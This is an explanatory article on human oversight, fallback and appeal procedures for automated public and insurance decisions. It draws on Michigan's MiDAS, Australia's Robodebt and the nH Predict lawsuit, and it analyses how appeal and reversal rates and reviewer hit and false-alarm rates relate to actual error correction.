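# Human oversight and fallback procedures for automated decisions, and the problem of voluntary enforcement

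## What are human oversight and fallback, and what makes them accountability safeguards?

Governments and companies use computer systems to decide who gets benefits, credit, medical care or work. An automated decision is a decision about a person that such a system makes or largely determines. The system may be a machine-learning model or a fixed set of programmed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, covers both. The provider is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions.

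Human oversight and fallback procedures are meant to keep automated decisions answerable to somebody. Human oversight is supervision of an automated system by people who can understand, override or stop it. A fallback procedure is the route by which a failed, wrong or disputed automated decision reaches a person who can correct it. An agency can have one without the other, for example if it has a well-staffed appeals desk but nobody watching the software. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) accordingly lists human oversight and a human route for exercising one's rights under separate principles.

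### One refused claim

Suppose a woman loses her job and applies online for unemployment benefit. The agency's software produces a refusal because the income she declared doesn't match her tax records. The mismatch arose because her old employer reported her last pay under the wrong month. A person could step in at five points.

A caseworker might have to approve the refusal before it goes out, and can then override the system by rejecting or changing its output. Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Here, that means the caseworker can see both income figures, has time to ring the employer, knows the benefit rules, and is free to pay the claim. A caseworker who approves the output without judging it independently is rubber-stamping. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* uses the term "quasi-automation"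 for processes that include people only as rubber stamps. One cause of rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it.

The agency could instead let refusals go out by default and have someone monitor the system. A supervisor who reads the daily figures might notice a jump in refusals over mismatched income and halt the run. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that the organisation must deliberately assign particular people to this task and train them for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a supervisor who sees the jump but cannot stop the run provides little oversight by that standard.

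Once the letter arrives, the woman could ask for a person to review the decision. Without such a review, an error like hers can be expensive. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, a chapter of a 2022 US blueprint for automated systems, describes a fraud detector for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people whose files had slight discrepancies. They lost wages and tax refunds with no chance to explain themselves.

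She might also have avoided the software from the start. A human alternative is a way to get the same service or decision from a person without using the automated system. Colorado made applicants for unemployment benefits verify their identity with a smartphone and had no human option readily available. According to the same White House chapter, many people could not get their benefits as a result.

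Lastly, a person can take over when the software breaks down or meets a case it cannot handle. The EDPS gives an example almost identical to this woman's situation. A welfare system ought to recognise when income records conflict with declared income and pass the case to a human operator. The EDPS warns that software may register high uncertainty and carry on anyway if nobody has built in a way to escalate the case. Gaube and colleagues treat such a handover as less demanding than spotting errors in a system that appears to be working. The woman may well need someone to spot the error, since the software can process her refusal like any other.

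Approval, monitoring and takeover can all save her claim without her doing anything. Review on request and the human alternative can help only if she knows they exist, and the EDPS points out that people do not always know that an automated system is making decisions about them.

### Inside the decision or outside it

Writers on this subject often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they disagree about what either phrase means. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead use a causal test, which asks whether the process could produce a decision without the person. If it could not, the person's role is constitutive, and Baum and Laux compare the person to a gate. The caseworker whose signature the letter needs has this role, even if signing has become routine. If the process produces a decision by default and the person can only prevent or change it,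 as with the supervisor with the daily figures, the role is corrective, and they compare the person to a switch.

A small setting can turn a gate into a switch. If the software sends a refusal only when the caseworker approves it, the caseworker is a gate. If it sends the refusal unless the caseworker objects within an hour, the caseworker is a switch. When the caseworker is off sick, the first arrangement sends no refusals and the second sends all of them. Baum and Laux rightly argue that the two human roles differ in kind, although a well-known scale of automation puts them on neighbouring steps, as if the machine had only slightly more authority in the second.

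What overseers can correct also depends on when they act. Someone monitoring in real time can stop this refusal, but someone who reads the logs every Friday can change only how the software treats later applicants, unless the agency holds its letters until that review. Overseers can also make corrections in advance, for instance by forbidding automatic refusals when the mismatch is smaller than a month's pay, and then adjust the limit based on the results.

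Review on request does not fit neatly into this scheme, because the appeals officer reverses an individual decision that has already taken effect, whereas Baum and Laux's delayed reviewers act on future decisions. They acknowledge that the classification depends on where the decision process is taken to end. If the process includes the appeal, the officer is an ordinary corrector who acts before the final answer. The human alternative is easier to classify because it is a separate process in which a person is the gate.

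Baum and Laux describe oversight in the legal sense as a corrective role whose holder must also be prepared for the job and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene. Clicking "approve" on every claim does not make a caseworker an overseer. An understaffed agency will still be tempted to give one caseworker both jobs, and there are reasons to expect that person to do neither well. The approval step is part of the process, and the queue stops when the caseworker stops, but an overseer should be asking whether that process, including the caseworker's own approvals, is going wrong. Baum and Laux see conflicts of interest in combining the jobs, as well as a loss of critical distance and an opening for automation bias.

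Pressure from the employer makes this worse. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax data between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed notices without reviewing them properly. In Poland, job-centre advisers could override software that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. But the advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

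Splitting the jobs also has a drawback, because a person who only watches loses practice and engagement and so may be less ready when something goes wrong. Where one caseworker has to do both jobs, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer higher up, who looks at patterns across many claims or at compliance with the law. They also suggest designing the software to show the caseworker where an independent benchmark gives a different result. Their argument is conceptual. It gives good reason to worry about the double role, but they ran no experiment to measure how much damage the role does.

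### What accountability adds

None of this yet makes the agency accountable to anyone. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be fines, damages or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a failing and leave parliament to apply pressure.

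In the woman's case, the actor is the agency. A human reviewer inside it can supply much of what Bovens describes. The reviewer can find out why the software refused the claim, question the staff who run it, judge the refusal wrong, and explain all this to the woman. The reviewer may also be able to pay her, but that is control over an outcome. Bovens distinguishes control from accountability because a person can direct what happens without anyone having to justify anything.

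The reviewer cannot oblige the agency to explain why it ran the software on unreliable tax data, or penalise it for doing so. The reviewer works for the agency and answers to its managers. The woman needs an outside body, such as a tribunal, an ombudsman or a data protection authority, to hold the agency to an obligation it cannot drop, judge its conduct and impose consequences that matter in practice.

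The strength of this conclusion depends on a disputed part of the definition of accountability. Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, since that possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". An agency that publishes its appeal statistics and replies to its critics is accountable under the looser definition, but under Bovens's it is only transparent, which is a precondition for accountability. His definition suits the present question better because a refused claimant cannot use a published error rate against the agency.

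The stricter definition still allows some voluntary arrangements. Bovens accepts that an actor may take on the obligation itself, as with a voluntary audit, and that consequences may be informal. But he doubts whether accounts to interest groups and public panels always qualify, because these groups often have no way to judge or sanction. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, which is a quality of organisations that behave well, from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement that lets a forum hold them to account. An agency whose director insists on careful reviews has the virtue, but if the next director abandons them, a forum needs a mechanism to hold the agency to account. Bovens writes about public bodies, but the same test works for a bank or an employer.

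### From France in 1978 to today's rules

France legislated on automated decisions as early as 1978. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) is the final text of what became the country's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Under Article 2, courts could not base a decision that appraised human conduct on an automated profile of the person at all, while public authorities and private organisations could not use one as their sole basis. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law also created a forum, a commission of seventeen members who took instructions from no authority and could not be ministers or hold shares in computing companies. It could inspect on site, receive complaints, issue warnings and report offences to prosecutors. The government still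 cited the rule about courts, by then Article 10 of the same law, in a reply that the Assemblée nationale published after 2016.

Few countries copied the French rule until Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive required every member state to grant people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and rested solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the motives through the directive's drafts. The European Commission worried that people would lose any influence over decisions that institutions made about them from their "data shadow". By 1992 it also feared that a human decision-maker would give too much weight to a seemingly objective result, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". It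 suggested that a lender could approve loans automatically but should not refuse one until somebody had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because several conditions all had to hold before it applied. National legislators could prohibit the decisions outright, as Belgium's did, or leave each person to invoke the right, as legislators in Norway, a non-EU country, did. Even if a person objected successfully, the organisation only had to review its criteria critically and could then keep them. Bygrave's firmer interpretation of the word "solely" still matters. He held that a decision counts as automated if a person formally makes it without actively assessing the machine's result.

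Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now contains the 1995 rule, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Rules elsewhere are diverging. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom has permitted most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, since February 2026, while new duties in California start in January 2027.

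### Four degrees of compulsion

Two organisations can promise the same human review and be under very different pressure to provide it. It helps to separate four degrees.

| Degree of compulsion | Who decides whether the safeguard applies | What can follow if the organisation ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The organisation | Nothing in law |
| A duty without a penalty | The law | Criticism or a warning, but no penalty for that breach |
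| A duty whose scope the bound party decides | The organisation | Nothing, once it has decided that the duty does not apply |
| A duty enforced from outside | A regulator or court | An order, a fine or a reversed decision |

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out principles that would give the refused woman an opt-out "where appropriate" and a person to consider her problem quickly. But its legal disclaimer states that the document is non-binding and creates no right that anyone could enforce against the US government.

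Article 2 of the French law imposed a duty without a penalty. The law's penal chapter set prison terms of up to three years for running a system without the required declaration or published act, and up to five for some kinds of unlawful record-keeping, but none of its articles named Article 2. An agency that let a computer decide alone could expect a warning from the commission rather than prosecution.

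An organization decides how far its own duty extends when nobody checks how it interprets words such as "solely" or "appropriate". The EDPS describes deployers who believe that no automated decision takes place as long as a human makes the final choice. If their belief determines whether the rule applies, a caseworker's signature is enough to exempt the woman's refusal. The EDPS would presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

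When enforcement comes from outside, the organisation no longer decides this question itself. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it, which brought credit bureaus as well as lenders under Article 22. Regulators can also fine organisations for breaches, and Rijo links a fine of €825 million against Uber to the same article.

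Voluntary compliance means following a safeguard that no outside body can compel, as an agency does when it takes up the blueprint's advice. Under voluntary enforcement, the organisation bound by a safeguard decides whether the safeguard applies and whether it has been met, and faces no outside penalty. In Bovens's terms, the actor serves as its own forum. This describes a company that adopts advice as internal policy and then polices itself and, in practice, an agency under a statutory duty that no regulator ever checks.

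Self-assessment does not make enforcement voluntary if an outside body can inspect. Under the 1978 law, a private company declared that its own processing met the legal requirements and could start once it had a receipt, but the commission could inspect it later. Without such a body, the agency may still review the woman's claim properly, but if it tells her that the caseworker's signature already was the review, she has nobody outside the agency to complain to.

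## How does a fallback procedure work, and how many errors does it correct?

The woman whose claim the software refused will get her money only if several things happen in order. She has to learn that her claim was refused and why, then ask for a review. Someone with her file and the authority to change the result has to decide the claim again. The agency must enter the new decision in all its records, undo whatever the refusal caused in the meantime, and repair the fault so that it doesn't affect the next claimant. If it also publishes figures on its reviews, outsiders can judge whether the procedure works.

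The fallback chapter of the White House's non-binding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covers most of these steps. It says human review should be proportionate, accessible, convenient, equitable, timely, effective and maintained. It sets no numerical limits for any of these seven criteria, such as a maximum wait in days, so an agency has to work out what each one means for its own system.

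### From the refusal letter to the corrected record

The letter should give the woman the reason for the refusal, the way to contest it and the deadline. If it mentions only "excess income", nothing prompts her to ask her old employer for a corrected pay record. The White House describes good notice mainly for people who want to opt out of an automated system. It says they should get short, clear instructions that are easy to find, and that the organisation should check that users understand them. Someone contesting a decision needs all of this, plus the reason for the decision.

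She then needs a way to ask for the review. A fallback is accessible if people can find and use it, whether by phone, on paper or in person. The White House wants organisations to test it on people who had trouble with the automated system, because they may be the most likely to need a human. An appeal form behind the same online login that locked a claimant out would not be accessible. A fallback's convenience is judged against the automated route. If the woman applied from home in ten minutes, an appeal that requires a day's travel to a benefits office is too burdensome.

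To meet the test of equity, the agency has to compare access to review and its results across groups of claimants. An overall success rate can hide that the procedure mostly serves people with a lawyer or a persistent relative.

Proportionality is largely about staffing. The White House expects more reviewers, training and supervision when a system can have a greater effect on someone's rights or livelihood. Reviewers also need to feel free to act on what they find. In one of the White House's examples, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain relief. Even after she found the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system.

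Whether a review is timely depends on how soon the harm would occur. For systems that can withhold wages or impose other immediate financial penalties, the White House wants review to be available at once, and before the harm where possible. US elections offer a working model. If signature-matching software wrongly flags a postal ballot and an official's review doesn't resolve it, laws in at least 24 states let the voter fix the problem so that the vote still counts. Health insurance can be much slower. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a study by the US health department's inspector general, describes an 81-year-old cancer patient whose insurer refused a CT scan. Her doctor needed five weeks and an appeal to get it approved.

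The White House considers a procedure effective if, when a reviewer overrules the software, the agency enters the new decision in every part of the system, reverses the consequences of the old one, and guards against the same error in future. In the woman's case, the agency has to release her arrears and close any debt-collection file, and somebody has to correct the income record that would otherwise trigger the same mismatch next month.

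Approvals sometimes get lost between parts of a system. In one case HHS OIG reviewed, an insurer had authorised radiation therapy for a 74-year-old with prostate cancer, but its payment software did not recognise the authorised dates and rejected the $668 bill. At another insurer, a programming mistake kept certain claims from being sent to manual review. The insurer discovered this only when the inspector general asked for the file on one $108 bill. It then reported that the same mistake might have affected 163 more payment requests, which a reviewer would not have corrected by simply paying the $108.

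The last of the seven tests, maintenance, requires an agency to keep its reviewers for as long as the software runs. The White House also wants regular public figures on how many people ask for review, how many have to ask repeatedly, and the average and longest waits. Such figures should include counts as well as percentages. Federal rules now make many US health insurers publish the share of appealed refusals that they reverse, but not the number of appeals. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, points out that an insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

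### The appeal arithmetic

Even a procedure that passes all seven tests corrects only the errors that reach it. If people have to ask for review, two numbers determine how many that is:

**share of errors corrected = share of wronged people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed**

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. If 12% of them appeal, reviewers see 1,200 cases, and if they reverse 80% of those, they correct 960. That is 9.6% of the errors, and the other 9,040 refusals stand. Better reviewers would not help much, because review can correct only the errors that people appeal, and even perfect reviewers would correct only 1,200. If twice as many people appealed and reviewers still reversed 80% of the cases, the agency would correct 1,920.

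An agency can rarely fill in this formula because nobody has identified which of its refusals were wrong. Published appeal statistics cover all refusals, so multiplying the appeal rate by the reversal rate gives the share of all refusals that appeals overturned, not the share of errors corrected.

The reversal rate also doesn't measure the system's error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample, and those with a strong case have more reason to appeal. Suppose the 10,000 wrong refusals are among 100,000 refusals in total, and nobody with a justified refusal appeals. Reviewers will reverse 80% of appeals, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. If all 100,000 refusals were wrong, with the same 12% of people appealing and the same 80% of appeals succeeding, the reversal rate would still be 80%.

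A reversal does not always mean that the original decision was a mistake. A claimant may win by sending in a document that was missing the first time, and the original refusal may have been reasonable given what was on file. A reviewer can also repeat the software's error and uphold a refusal that was wrong.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best data on appeals come from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. More than half of its beneficiaries are in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the cover. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per person, so they can gain by refusing care. Many costly services need the insurer's approval in advance, known as prior authorization. Both people and software take part in these decisions, so the statistics measure how an appeal procedure performs, not how accurate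 any algorithm is.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest figures for the whole programme. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so appeals overturned about 9% of all refusals. Patients and doctors did not appeal the other 3.6 million or so refusals.

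These numbers give only a wide range for the error rate. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, at least 9% of refusals were at least partly wrong. The upper limit is about 98%, because insurers upheld only around 2% of all refusals on appeal and nobody re-examined those that were not appealed.

Finding the true error rate requires someone to check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. HHS OIG did this with 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's rules, and doctors judged medical need where it was in question. The office estimated that 13.3% of refusals were for requests that met the coverage rules (95% confidence interval: 8.9% to 19.3%). Its earlier review of appeals from 2014 to 2016 found that insurers reversed about 75% of contested refusals.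 The years differ and the older figure includes refused payments, but the reversal rate among appealed refusals is still a poor estimate of the error rate among all refusals.

The sample also allows a rare direct estimate of the share of errors corrected. HHS OIG projected that in that one week the insurers refused 1,631 requests that met the rules, and that they reversed 343 of those refusals, about 21%, within three months. The sample is so small that the true share could be much higher or lower. The insurers approved every sampled request that met the rules and was appealed. The other four-fifths of the refusals stood because nobody appealed them.

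Even here, it is not always clear whether a denial was wrong. Some insurers had applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. The inspector general could not tell from federal guidance whether this was allowed, but found that traditional Medicare would probably have paid.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two inspector general reports on requests from June 2024. These more recent data separate three kinds of care after a hospital stay, provided by long-term care hospitals (for patients with several serious conditions), inpatient rehabilitation facilities (for people recovering from strokes and similar events), and skilled nursing facilities (for short-term nursing and therapy). The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

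| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals overturned through appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals over skilled nursing succeeded more than twice as often as other appeals, but so few people appealed that the procedure overturned only a slightly larger share of refusals. The average refusal delayed care by five to six days, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

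Averages hide large differences between patients and between insurers. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), HHS OIG reports that insurers and their contractors refused skilled nursing to 40% of the nursing home residents who requested it, compared with 11% of other patients who did. In the companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, the success rate of rehabilitation appeals ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The same patient might therefore win an appeal at one insurer and lose it at another, although differences in the cases each insurer receives could explain part of the spread.

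Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, attributes the 95% reversal rate for skilled nursing largely to UnitedHealth, the biggest insurer in the programme, which received 42% of the appeals and reversed 99.7% of them. This is only part of the explanation, because the other insurers must have reversed about 92% of theirs for the overall rate to be 95%.

Insurers give way almost every time someone appeals, perhaps because many of the refusals were wrong. HHS OIG concludes that some patients did not at first get care they needed. KFF adds that if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there damages the insurer's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to refuse often and concede whenever someone objects.

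Figures for 2025 fit this explanation. KFF found that large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. Neither of those two markets automatically sends upheld refusals to an outside reviewer. But patients and services differ across the three markets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of outside review.

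The 67% covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, weighted by enrolment, while the 80.7% covers the whole Medicare Advantage programme, so the difference does not show that appeals became less successful after 2024. The same six insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025. They did not have to publish how many people appealed, so readers cannot calculate from these reports what share of refusals the insurers overturned.

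### The dispute over nH Predict

UnitedHealth is also defending a lawsuit over whether it let software make decisions that it had promised people would make. The software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages such care for several insurers. In 2023, patients' families and others brought a proposed class action, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They accuse the company of wrongfully refusing care by using AI "in place of real medical professionals", according to the complaint as quoted in the law firm AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. The complaint also put the tool's error rate above 90%, based on refusals that were later reversed on appeal. For the reasons above, those reversals don't establish that error rate, even if every one of them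 was correct.

These are allegations, and UnitedHealth denies the central one. When the plaintiffs asked who had developed nH Predict, the company objected that the question rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions. In its *Order* (2026) on the disclosure of evidence, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left the dispute over the tool's role for later. An earlier ruling had dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. It allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to go ahead because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore try to enforce the company's contractual promise of human judgement.

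In that March 2026 order, the court required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and on whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose its internal AI Review Board's discussions of the tool, and how naviHealth assessed and paid the staff who recommend care. But the company may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool, which the court did not consider relevant to a contract claim. The White House chapter had recommended access to source code in such disputes, under confidentiality where necessary.

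The case is still some way from a verdict. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set new deadlines for arguing whether the plaintiffs may sue as a class (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline for doing so (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

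Official investigators have made findings about naviHealth, but not about what its software did in any individual case. HHS OIG found that the company processed half of all skilled nursing requests and refused 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. In a July 2026 letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), two senators restated an earlier finding that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. The timing suggests that the software may have contributed to the increase, but a purchase also changes staff, targets and procedures.

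The senators also reported that UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, against an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. According to a sworn declaration that the Minnesota court accepted, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals, so the tool does not explain that gap.

All the insurers told the subcommittee that humans had to make every final refusal, but the subcommittee documented ways in which employees may have been under pressure to follow the machine's recommendation. The letter also asks UnitedHealthcare how many patients won an appeal and then received another refusal for the same or similar care, and how soon they received a new notice ending their coverage. Ordinary appeal statistics would miss these repeat refusals, because a patient who wins on Monday and receives a new termination notice on Thursday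 still counts as a success.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided by itself whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). MiDAS is the unnamed unemployment fraud detector in the White House's list of examples.

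Government Technology reports that MiDAS falsely accused at least 20,000 people. Michigan's penalty was four times the sum in dispute, the highest in the country, so an alleged $3,000 overpayment could bring a $12,000 penalty. The state also garnished people's wages and seized their tax refunds. The agency stopped letting the system run without human intervention in August 2015, although its records indicate that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year earlier.

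Appeals were a poor remedy because the procedure failed at its first step, notifying the accused. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit which found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. The auditor's report of April 2016 told the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). By then the agency had promised that employees would double-check the system's findings, but this did not help people whose deadlines had already passed.

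The figures reported about MiDAS show how easily people confuse reversal rates with error rates. The state auditor found in February 2016 that appeals had confirmed fraud in only 8% of cases. Open Minds reported this as a 92% error rate, but it was the share of accusations that failed among those people had managed to contest. Later in 2016, a state review of some of the flagged cases found 93% of them wrong. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a further review by the Michigan agency of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had examined that year.

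The 47.5% from another group of cases suggests that the appeals were not representative, despite the close match between 92% and 93%. None of the three percentages applies to all 53,633 cases. If at least 20,000 of those cases were false accusations, the error rate was at least about 37%, which is damning even without the higher percentages.

The state corrected most of these errors by reopening cases in bulk, whether or not anyone had appealed. This avoids the limit on how many errors appeals can correct, because a wronged person does not have to know about the error or meet a deadline. In August 2017 the agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had finished the review and was refunding more than $20.8 million. Some recipients had by then waited more than three years, and a refund does not undo harm suffered in the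 meantime, such as a missed rent payment.

Some corrections also failed to reach every part of the system. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes a claimant named Christian, whom the agency had cleared of fraud. In 2021 it was still taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards a supposed debt of almost $2,600, and the state had already intercepted her $614 tax refund in 2017. A lawyer who represents such claimants told the outlet that her experience was not unusual. By then Michigan required staff to review every accusation of fraud, but that rule covers the start of a case, and Christian's trouble came from what happened after a human had already decided in her favour.

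### Robodebt: winning the appeal and losing the argument

Robodebt, the Australian government's income-matching scheme, let people appeal outside the agency, and those who did won. Staff often failed to check its debt notices, but the main fault was how the scheme calculated debts. The tax office held annual income figures, but entitlement to benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme divided the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

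Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. By that calculation, they hid A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits and owe money back. To disprove this, people had to find payslips or bank records that could be years old.

They could ask the agency to reconsider and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set the debt aside. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove that someone owed a debt. His reasoning applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone, and he decided further cases the same way.

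The government did not appeal against these rulings. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions. First-tier rulings on social security were unpublished and settled only the case at hand, so the agency could accept each defeat, drop that person's debt and keep sending notices to everybody else. It stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, thirty-two months after the first of Carney's rulings. That same month, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student, was invalid.

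By then the scheme had grown too large for individual appeals to handle. In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 (88%) of them. As in Michigan, most people got their money back through a mass refund, which the government had announced in May 2020.

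By the White House's tests, the tribunal gave the people who reached it a fair hearing, and the agency carried out its rulings. But the agency did not guard against repeating the error. After the first ruling, it needed to find out how many other debts rested on the same calculation, and to stop collecting those debts until it knew. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, recommended that the government set up a system to bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and that important first-tier decisions be published.

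## Can human reviewers catch a machine's errors?

In Michigan and Australia, appeals helped only the people who made them. An agency could instead have someone check every decision before it goes out. This would also protect people who never appeal, but only if the checker can tell wrong decisions from right ones.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators, offers a way to measure how well reviewers catch errors. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she overrides, and the wrong outputs she lets through are misses. Her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she overrides. Both rates matter because a reviewer who overrides everything catches every error but also overturns every correct decision.

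### When review adds errors

Suppose benefits software makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. A caseworker catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 4% of the correct decisions. She corrects 30 errors and misses 20, but she also overrides 38 of the 950 correct decisions. The agency ends up with 58 wrong decisions, eight more than without the review.

The 4% does so much damage because there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. Review lowers the number of errors only if:

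**hit rate × share of outputs that are wrong > false-alarm rate × share of outputs that are correct**

When 5% of outputs are wrong, the hit rate has to be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. The caseworker's hit rate is only 15 times as high. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example.

| Change to the example | Wrong before review | Errors missed | Errors created | Wrong after review |
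|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (60% hits, 4% false alarms) | 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 2% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Hit rate rises to 90% | 50 | 5 | 38 | 43 |
| Software makes twice as many errors | 100 | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Software makes a fifth as many errors | 10 | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Reviewer overrides more readily (80% hits, 12.3% false alarms) | 50 | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Reviewer overrides more reluctantly (40% hits, 1.2% false alarms) | 50 | 30 | 11 | 41 |

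In the last two rows, the caseworker is as good as before at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Only her threshold for overriding has changed, and the rates follow from the theory's standard model. An agency that worries about rubber-stamping and tells its staff to override more often could therefore more than double its errors. Better software also makes review harder to justify. When only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, review by the original caseworker more than quadruples the agency's errors.

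These totals give every error equal weight, but errors are rarely equally harmful. If the caseworker reviews only refusals, she corrects an error by paying an eligible person and creates one by paying someone who doesn't qualify. The 30 corrections outweigh the 38 new errors if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Many people would accept that weighting for unemployment benefit.

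The example's rates are invented, but *EduPanel* (2026) reports real ones from experts who checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors among the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. A caseworker who overrode decisions at those rates would correct 22 of the example's 50 errors and create 95 new ones. She would reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 18.5% of the software's decisions were wrong.

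Reviewers who spot an error don't always correct it either. The experts in that experiment revised their own ratings in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error, and in 17% after seeing a correct rating. Planners without such measurements have to assume a correction rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the US food-benefit programme in which AI flags suspect payments for a person to correct. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, and 21 did when reviewers corrected all of them.

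### Automation bias

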